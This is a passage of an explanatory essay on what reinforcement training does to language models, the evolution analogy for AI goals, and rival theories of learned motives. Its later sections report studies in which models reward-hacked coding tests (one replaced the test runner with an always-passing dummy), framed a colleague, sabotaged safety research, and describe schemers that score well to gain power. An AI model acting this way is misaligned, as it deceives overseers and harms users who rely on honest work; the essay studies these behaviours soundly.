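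*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. The original model's most probable answer was wrong on 29 school mathematics problems that it got right after reward training. It solved all 29 when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each. The original model already had a fair chance of solving these problems, though, since a single sampled answer was right 23.5% of the time. In another experiment, 2,000 further steps of training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a larger improvement in formatting.

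### A few changed decisions

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested which changes produce the gain from reward training. On 120 hard competition problems, reward training raised a model's single-attempt success from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens and raised success to 18.4%. When the only change was to make the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, success rose to 13.2%.

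The original model could evidently produce most of each answer itself, but making its likely answers even likelier brought no gain on these problems. Changing 4% of the tokens still means about 250 changes in an answer of average length, and each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which again suggests that reward training had narrowed the range of answers.

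### New solutions from old steps

A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in a sense the original model can already produce every possible answer. But an answer may be too unlikely to turn up in practice. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and would probably fail 128 times in a row. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, the probability of solving the problem becomes 0.168, and the model has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

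Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success on the individual steps correlated strongly with success on the whole problems (0.69 to 0.96). Some skills got worse because training raises the average reward without protecting each skill. Wang and colleagues count the newly solvable problems as new capabilities, but it would also be accurate to say that training only sharpened the steps.

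In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence that training builds new behaviour, because they controlled everything their small model had seen. They pretrained it to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can rewrite "bae" as "bc" and then as "a". They then used reward training on problems too long to finish this way within the limit of 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reward training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", which the pretraining data had never shown as single steps.

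GRPO did better than a method closer to plain selection, which kept the model's successful answers and trained on them as labels. With that method, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers. GRPO made a step less likely if it was more common in failures than in successes.

The experiment also worked with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits. At the four levels of problems too long to solve step by step, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the model before reward training rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that the training had never required, and used it correctly in seven of the nine circuits where the researchers checked for it.

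These results are evidence against a fixed ceiling, but they are compatible with selection. A shortcut had to occur by chance before a reward could make it more common, and common shortcuts then made longer solutions possible. Shaping produces new behaviour in a pigeon the same way. We would expect a ceiling only if training chose from a fixed set of answers, as Bayes' rule does with hypotheses. Reward training keeps drawing new answers from a changing model, so it can both select existing behaviour and build new behaviour. Backpropagation does the building by changing the weights.

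### When reward training doesn't invent

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no new strategies in a different controlled task. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first taught models to work forwards through the operations, backwards from the result, or both, and then used reward training on longer problems:

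| Methods taught | Success before reward training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned which to use for each kind of problem. Models that could use only one method never learned the other, though the backward model's score on problems suited to its method rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Reward training taught a model to chain separate problems together only if the model had already seen two-part examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which reward training did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

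The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' models began to spread only after about 5,000. A whole new method is also harder to find by chance than a skipped step. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that even the shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data contained runs of several simplifying steps.

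Longer training has also raised the limit in ordinary language models. After training with ProRL, a 2025 method, a model could solve some problems that the original model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. In *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the number of problems a trillion-weight model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in reward training, then levelled off while single-attempt success kept rising. The paper describes this as discovery followed by sharpening. It still calls pretraining a "rigid upper bound", because reward training can't supply concepts missing from the pretraining data. A model can reach new solutions within that limit on its knowledge.

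Whether training builds new behaviour also depends on the choice of problems. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so the problems that most need a new approach provide no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why standard reward training struggles to take a model beyond its original limit, and that a curriculum can do so.

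### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians had not found a proof, so the models couldn't have copied one from their training text.

The proof doesn't show what reward training contributed. A system of this kind may combine pretraining, reward training, long reasoning and many attempts, and a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from a huge number of failures. To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers would have to test the model from before reward training with the same tools and number of attempts. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether the model learned new methods or became much better at combining old ones. The proof does count against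 the stronger claim that learning from human text limits a model to what people have already worked out.

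## What the evolution comparison predicts about AI goals

If training can build new behaviour, it may also build goals that nobody intended. AI safety researchers have long used human evolution as a guide to what those goals might be, because no other known process has produced minds as capable as ours. The argument goes:

1. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on more copies of their genes.
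2. It produced humans who mostly want other things, such as good food, sex and friendship, and who often use contraception.
3. Gradient descent is a similar process, since it keeps changing a network to improve a score, whatever goals the network acquires along the way.
4. Therefore a trained AI system may pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it on.

Biologists call the measure in the first premise inclusive fitness. It counts the gene copies an individual passes to its own children and those it helps relatives pass on.

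The third premise may still hold even if an ordinary gradient step isn't selection, because the argument needs only a limited similarity between the two. Natural selection acts on what organisms do and how they fare. Similarly, a loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same answers for different reasons have the same loss.

### An optimiser inside an optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the first technical statement of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They focused on trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for ways to achieve some objective, and called them mesa-optimizers. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimizer is an optimiser one level down, as Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains. In the comparison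 with evolution, natural selection is the upper-level optimiser and a human making plans is the lower-level one.

This gives developers two problems. The first, outer alignment, is choosing a loss that measures what they want. Solving it still leaves inner alignment, which is getting the model to pursue that objective and not some other one that happened to produce a low loss.

Hubinger and colleagues described their work as "still only speculative". They wrote that inner alignment isn't a concern if trained models rarely become optimisers, and that a model that isn't an optimiser might never push an objective far enough to do serious harm. A plant, similarly, is well adapted to its surroundings but has no plans that could turn against its own reproduction. Language models now carry out long tasks that require planning, which makes the problem harder to dismiss on these grounds, although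 a model can plan how to finish an assigned task without having a fixed goal of its own.

### Squirrels and sweet food

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known current version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they explain why selection tends to produce substitutes for its own measure of success. For example, squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had a brain capable of wanting descendants, foreseeing winter and hiding nuts for those reasons. An urge to hide nuts worked well enough.

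Human tastes have a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before anyone understood nutrition, and a link between sweetness and pleasure could evolve more easily than a built-in concept of healthy food. Sweetness was then a good proxy for nutrition. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the small difference between what people pursued and what helped them grew large after "a technological upgrade" brought Oreos and Doritos.

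Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in chatbots that flatter their users. Training data often fit both "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say you helped", and Yudkowsky and Soares think current models have learned too much of the second. They expect a superintelligent system to have stranger goals and to cause human extinction as a side effect. This prediction is much stronger than the conclusion that a trained system *may* pursue another goal.

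### Could abilities outrun training?

Human abilities grew enormously within a few thousand years, while the brain changed very little. Soares and others expect a similar jump in AI, often called the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly start to spread across many fields and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working.

Yudkowsky made the point about speed in *Surprised by Brains*, an early dialogue whose characters discuss brains before civilisation exists. The sceptic thinks brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, in which case they would need billions of years to catch up with it. The believer expects brains to be about a thousand times faster once many of them build on one another's work.

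Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the jump in human capabilities by how little learning evolution passes between generations. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and they change very slowly. Culture let people pass on some of their learning, and the gain was huge because so much had been lost before.

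Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person for each step of natural selection.

AI developers don't train this way. They put most of their computation into training one large model directly, and SGD's changes to its weights stay there. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, according to Pope, a developer would have to:

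1. deliberately create an inner optimiser whose own loss function doesn't mention human values;
2. give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process;
3. let it run without supervision or limits.

Pope compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to drawing lessons about car safety from a company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but that is little evidence about the risks of cars with ordinary hubcaps. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research, but regards that as a different mechanism with different risks.

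### Are modern humans a new training run?

Pope applies the same reasoning to contraception. A modern person's brain never trained on the savannah, because it began learning at birth, from modern experiences. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate "training runs" on different data, whose different behavior should surprise no one. The usual comparison instead treats modern humans as if evolution had trained them on the savannah and they were then moved to a new environment.

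This matches Byrnes's view that the genome corresponds to the code for a learning system. Byrnes repeated this view in reply to CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), but noted that another school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Byrnes placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

The strength of Pope's objection depends on how much of what people want is innate. Newborns prefer sweet tastes, which fits the story of an old drive in a new environment, but people don't crave ice cream until they've tasted it, as in Pope's account. Most human desires probably have both innate and learned parts, so the ice cream example is a poor match for a network whose weights all come from one training run.

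### Replies to Pope

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope's standard of evidence is too strict. He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, anyone would find that reassuring about AI. He concluded that the opposite observation must count as some evidence for concern.

Pope answered that such a world is nearly impossible, given how evolution works. The disagreement can be put in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that optimisation generally leads to sudden jumps, and that the hypothesis would make the human jump certain:

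| Chance of the human jump if there is no general tendency | Probability of a general tendency afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

Pope thinks the chance was close to 100%, because evolution's waste was enough to produce the jump. If so, the human example adds no evidence. Mowshowitz is right that evidence of this kind usually has some weight, though it may not be much.

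Mowshowitz also rejected Pope's three conditions, arguing that an inner optimiser could be dangerous whether or not anyone created it deliberately, and that it need only outperform the outer process at the tasks that matter, not be a billion times more powerful. This is a good reply about inner alignment in general, but Pope's conditions cover only a jump in capability with the same causes as the human one.

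Mowshowitz was not reassured by the point about training runs either, because if what people want depends so heavily on the details of their upbringing, an AI system's goals may depend just as heavily on its data and training conditions, which developers keep changing. Pope was not alarmed by this, since something has to produce a system's goals and developers control much of that process.

Another critic thinks Pope has the history of culture wrong. Before humans appeared, animals already had many ways besides genes to pass information to their young, including imitation, parental teaching and hormones before birth. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which may help it to imitate. If passing on more learning had been so valuable, animals would probably have evolved to make greater use of these channels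 long before humans.

This critic saw culture as a new evolutionary search, in which ideas spread between brains and improved much faster than genes. The search might have begun with a small discovery rather than an increase in how much information one generation could pass to the next. A defender of Pope objected that, without symbolic language, none of the older ways of passing on information could convey much general knowledge. The critic replied that language is the kind of invention that could cause an abrupt change.

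These replies weaken Pope's claim to have fully explained the human jump, but they don't show that AI will have one. If we don't know what caused the jump, we don't know whether that cause is present in AI training. The same critic is also sceptical of strong conclusions drawn from evolution in either direction.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Some people object to the first premise. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. The basic theory of evolution doesn't even need the word "fitness". If fitness is a measurement, there was never a goal of maximising it that humans could have abandoned. Selection favoured particular traits, such as hiding nuts before winter, in particular places.

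This is a fair correction to the claim that evolution was "trying" to make people want descendants. But the argument can be made without that claim, because it requires only that a process can favour creatures that do well on some measure without making them care about that measure. Training also differs from evolution in that developers have aims and choose a loss to serve them.

Other critics deny that humans have done badly by this measure, since there are about eight billion people and only 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Others reply that birth rates in many rich countries are too low to replace the population, and that people could have far more children if they wanted to. Human desires have served reproduction very well so far, but they differ from a desire to reproduce as much as possible.

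### Breeding instead of evolution

Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers choose what to reward and can change it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, therefore considers animal breeding a better comparison. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, those humans would quite likely have both traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. The method might still fail for beings with abilities far beyond ours.

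*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops this idea using dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay notes that superintelligent dogs might still decide to replace humans with better owners, so it doesn't treat these traits as proof of safety.

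The essay also argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding, partly because it doesn't have to wait for useful variation. A dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion, but a language model can describe it in detail. The essay acknowledges that knowing what people want doesn't guarantee caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, noting that one can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

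A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, answered the comparison between AI training and animal breeding with the example of tigers. Deer and other prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage left tigers with fur that looks bright orange to us. Developers could likewise select for good behaviour on their tests and get a system that is odd in ways the tests don't measure. Even in dog breeding, selecting pugs for their looks also gave them breathing problems.

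The tiger example shows that unwanted traits can survive selection, but not how often they will. In reply, another writer pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so training doesn't pick at random from everything that passes the tests. Mingard and colleagues' million training runs support this, since most of them ended in one of a small number of solutions. Developers can also supply billions of examples, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak English. But the simplest rule that fits the data may still not be the one the developers wanted.

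### When the differences make things worse

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think some differences increase the danger. The human genome is too small to hold a complete guide to deception, so a simple way for evolution to make people seem like good friends was to make them really value friendship. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so they infer that it has less need to make an AI really value friendship for the AI to seem like a good friend.

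This guess is plausible, but it weakens their argument. The more the two processes differ in the motives they produce, the less we can infer from the human case about what gradient descent will do.

The evolution comparison might also predict selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* considers it plausible that intelligent aliens would share our selfishness and hunger for power, because they would probably have evolved through ruthless competition. A gradient step involves no competing organisms, so it doesn't favour selfishness for that reason. Selection between finished systems could favour it if companies keep copying and deploying whichever ones are best at gaining customers or influence. That prediction is about the market for AI, so it would hold even if training were nothing like evolution.

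### Does the prediction need evolution at all?

The prediction depends on the claim that optimising for X need not produce a desire for X. The two-answer model can illustrate this without any mutation, reproduction or population. Suppose that in every training question the correct answer is also the longer one. One version of the model learns to choose the correct answer, while another learns to choose the longer one. The developers then write a new question whose correct answer is shorter:

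| What the model learned | Probability of the correct answer in training | Loss in training | Probability of the correct answer to the new question | Loss on the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Choose the longer answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Developers can't tell from the training questions which rule the model has learned. If they add the new question to the training data, then in the second version the slope for the correct answer's score is −0.99, so the next training step makes a large correction. If the question first comes up after training, there is no further step to correct the model.

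This example also shows how much developers gain by controlling the training signal. According to a summary of Pope's earlier essay, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, evolution couldn't punish a liking for ice cream because there was no ice cream, whereas developers can punish behaviour they don't want. This advantage holds only in situations that developers can foresee or create, and only if they can recognise the bad behaviour. They can't simply read a model's goals from its weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares this to predicting how a person will behave from their DNA, and says engineers know even less about weights.

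Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises their argument as covering minds produced either by natural selection or by training on data. In Byrnes's story, a designer named Ev chooses human drives carefully, but people still surprise her by exploring video games instead of the countryside and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

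The weak prediction, that a system may learn the wrong goal, applies to any training on limited data. The strong prediction, that it almost certainly will, requires evidence about which goals networks tend to learn. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, objects that people constantly train networks to do specific tasks and succeed. That success is good evidence about situations like those in training, but weaker evidence about a much more capable system with many more options.

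Oliver Sourbut, a researcher sympathetic to the evolution comparison, treats it as a reasonable starting point for questions with little direct evidence. Specific facts about how networks learn should easily override it, though Sourbut doubts researchers will always have those facts in advance. That seems the right weight to give a single example from biology. Researchers can now train networks on data that fit two different goals, then test which goal they pursue when the two call for different actions.

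## What the reinforcement and optimisation views predict about AI goals

If the correct answer is always the longer one, a model can learn to choose either the correct answer or the longer answer and get the same loss. Similarly, when two features always occur together, a history of survival or reward does not show which one an animal now responds to.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes sit above a series of shelves, and the holes in the shelves get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls get all the way down. If all the smallest balls are green, there has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size. The balls got through because they were small, and would still have done so if they had been painted red.

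Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection can't support this distinction. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark specks. In a pond where all the specks are flies, "it snaps at flies" and "it snaps at specks" fit the frog's success equally well. A breeder could have one of these descriptions in mind when choosing which frogs to breed, but natural selection involves no such intention. They thought Skinner's theory failed in the same way, because a history of reinforcement also fits several descriptions of what the animal learned.

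The usual reply is that causes can operate without a mind. Food kept the frog's ancestors alive and specks as such didn't, so there was selection for catching food. This seems right as an account of the frog's past, but its brain may still respond to specks. In 1961 George Reynolds fed two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, then showed them the triangle and the red separately. One bird pecked mainly at the red and the other mainly at the triangle, so they had learned different things under the same reward rule.

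### Rival predictions

The simplest reading of conditioning predicts that a system trained with reward will come to want reward and, given the chance, would seize control of the scoring program and stop doing the task.

AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) rejects this for policy-gradient methods such as PPO in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about the button only if they were already guiding the robot. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the agent need not aim at reward. An intelligent robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it could train away the robot's goal of binning rubbish.

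Turner makes two concessions that matter for language models. The first is that if a system trains on many different tasks, all of them could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only one would strengthen its thoughts about rubbish. The second is that Turner had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which may already have learned a great deal about rewards and grading.

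Ringer makes a similar case in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). People imagine training a model as giving biscuits to a dog, which learns to sit because it likes them. Ringer instead compares it to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, without giving out any biscuits. Ringer is right that the model normally doesn't receive the reward, but a gradient step adjusts the model without rejecting any alternatives.

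Mallen and Shlegeris offer a more general account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A motive gains influence over a model if acting on it leads training to strengthen it. They describe three kinds of motive that could do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else that closely causes training to keep them.
- Schemers want something that being kept makes possible, such as long-term power, and score well as a means to it.
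- Kludges are patchworks of narrow motives that together earn a high reward.

The motive developers intended may do worse than these if the reward is flawed. Suppose "follow instructions" starts with 95% of the influence over a coding model and "pass the tests" has 5%. One test in ten is faulty and rewards only the second motive, so "follow instructions" earns an average reward of 0.9 and "pass the tests" earns 1. If influence followed the replicator equation, the two motives would have equal influence after about 28 rounds. With one faulty test in a hundred, it would take about 290. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect the outcome to depend on starting probabilities as well as on reward, much as a Bayesian posterior depends on its prior.

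The model helps sort candidates, but it can't show which is most likely without those starting probabilities. It also omits some influences. For example, an early penalty might stop an AI system from ever trying a trick that would have been rewarded later. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), names the effect of an AI system's own reflection on its motives as the most important omission.

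Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, because it has to predict human writing. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They predict that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that response. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, which would explain "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm humans.

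On the optimisation view, gradient descent finds one of many solutions that fit the data, and the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others) largely determine which one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect a network to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or bring reward more often. The optimisation view makes no definite prediction until someone has measured the biases.

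The accounts differ about a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests:

| Account | What the model has learned | Where it should misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | to want a high score | wherever it can tell what earns one |
| Turner | computations that led to reward | mostly in similar tasks |
| Behavioural selection | any motive that training keeps | depends on the motive |
| Persona selection | to be the kind of character who cheats | in unrelated situations too |
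| Optimisation | whichever solution its biases favour | depends on the biases |

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the classic test with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

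A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in this way on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Agents often hit the coin by accident as they run, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In Sober's terms, there was selection for touching the coin, and it produced an agent that runs to the right. This counts against the assumption that a system comes to want whatever its reward measures. Turner and Ringer can explain the result, since both "go to the coin" and "go right" preceded reward, but neither account predicts which the agent would learn.

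Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well during training, so the reward can't explain the preference. This favours the optimisation view. A finding about PPO in the game CoinRun also favours it. The actor, which chooses the moves, learned to go in a direction, while the critic learned to expect reward at a location.

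Another of their games fits Turner's account better. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Training had strengthened key collecting as a step towards reward until the agent pursued keys for their own sake.

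In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. If an agent that just runs right hits a randomly placed coin about 56% of the time, ignoring the coin in those levels lowers its average reward by less than 1%. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

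These results support Mallen and Shlegeris's claim that small differences in reward can determine which motives an AI develops. But small differences aren't always enough. In a maze with cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was sometimes a short distance away from it, and stopped only when the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large area.

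### Does cheating spread?

Language models have already learned far more than a game-playing agent has when reward training begins, so the training might have wider effects on them. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that developers didn't intend, for example by ending a program before the tests can check it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to do this in coding environments it uses for its own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic first told the models about the hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. Models that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people.

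The persona selection model predicts this kind of spread, since none of the rewards had been for sabotage. Turner's account is consistent with the spread if the strengthened computations are general enough, but gives less reason to expect it.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four open models in 2026. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst of these runs, misbehaviour rates averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across the misalignment tests. In one test, the model ran trading at a firm that would expand its role if another human manager broke the rules. The model with 32 billion weights framed a colleague in 27% of trials. A smaller model that had learned about the hacks from documents did so in up to 65%, but a comparison model that had no chance to hack also drifted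 towards misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed. The model's misalignment score rose as it learned to hack, but there was no such rise in runs where it never learned to.

But the effect almost vanished when models had to discover the hacks for themselves. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks in 2026. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in new coding tasks and in a chess test, but they scored about zero for misalignment on Anthropic's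 six tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke a change of character by telling a model during training that hacking was unsafe and unacceptable. If cheating reveals a bad character, cheating despite this warning should reveal a worse one. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but the model's wider behaviour didn't change. The models weren't immune to such a change, since both became broadly misaligned when trained on labelled examples of bad behaviour.

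This result favours Turner's account or one of Mallen and Shlegeris's kludges. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and only a weak drive to use them. They suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait associated with a malicious character. That could explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. The studies also differed in their models, tasks and training methods, so the explanation needs a direct test.

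### The same act under a different instruction

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions a model is given while it learns a behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals.

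The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Learning to write insecure code had made the model malicious more generally, but training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect. The model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed, so the instruction had limited the wider change of character without stopping the model from learning to write such code.

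Tan and colleagues found that an instruction prevented the malice only if it described the behaviour. A meaningless string of characters didn't prevent it, and neither did a harmless instruction worded much like a successful one. Conditioning predicts a different result. If the model simply learns to misbehave only when the instruction is present, as a pigeon learns to peck only under a green light, then any distinctive instruction should work.

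Tan and colleagues suggest that such an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In the two-answer model, for example, an instruction that raises the probability of answer A from 0.2 to 0.95 before the labelled step shrinks the slope for A's score from −0.8 to −0.05. Marks and colleagues instead explain the effect through character, with the analogy that a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, rather than learning to bully as a child praised for real bullying would. The explanations are compatible, since the first concerns the size of the update and the second concerns what it teaches.

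The method also worked when Jose and Stastny trained Llama with rewards and told it that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Llama learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. A theory that reward simply strengthens the preceding act can't explain this, because the acts and rewards were of the same kind with or without the instruction. Turner's account can explain the difference, because obeying an instruction and cheating may involve different computations even when they produce the same code.

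Results elsewhere are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked in 39.1% of cases when a new prompt discouraged it, compared with 42.7% under the training prompt. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their models.

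Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then defended this view even in debate. After it learned to hack, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without training on the documents. Other documents linked hacking to a style of moral reasoning that the model had not associated with it. After training on these, learning to hack did make the model reason in that style.

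They conclude that the documents could create a new association but not override one from pretraining. This is compatible with persona selection but makes the theory harder to use, because a model's stated opinion of an act poorly predicts which character training will elicit.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

Some 2026 results favour the simple prediction that Turner rejected. In March, OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or rewarded as reward training for capabilities continued. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, such training also made a model lean more towards hints about reward than direct instructions. A comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* quotes a finding that a model showed no sign of a misaligned persona, and adds that the model seemed fairly reward-seeking when it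 misbehaved.

Turner replies that reward hacking usually means finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and that this differs from pursuing reward for its own sake. The distinction is fair, but a model that works out what the grader will score highly, and does that instead of what the user asked, can be dangerous even if it does not pursue reward for its own sake. Turner's concession about training on many tasks is a reason to expect such models.

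Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest that the tendency to seek reward can be weak. Their models sought reward more often than before, but mainly when the scoring was obvious or the task resembled training. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped.

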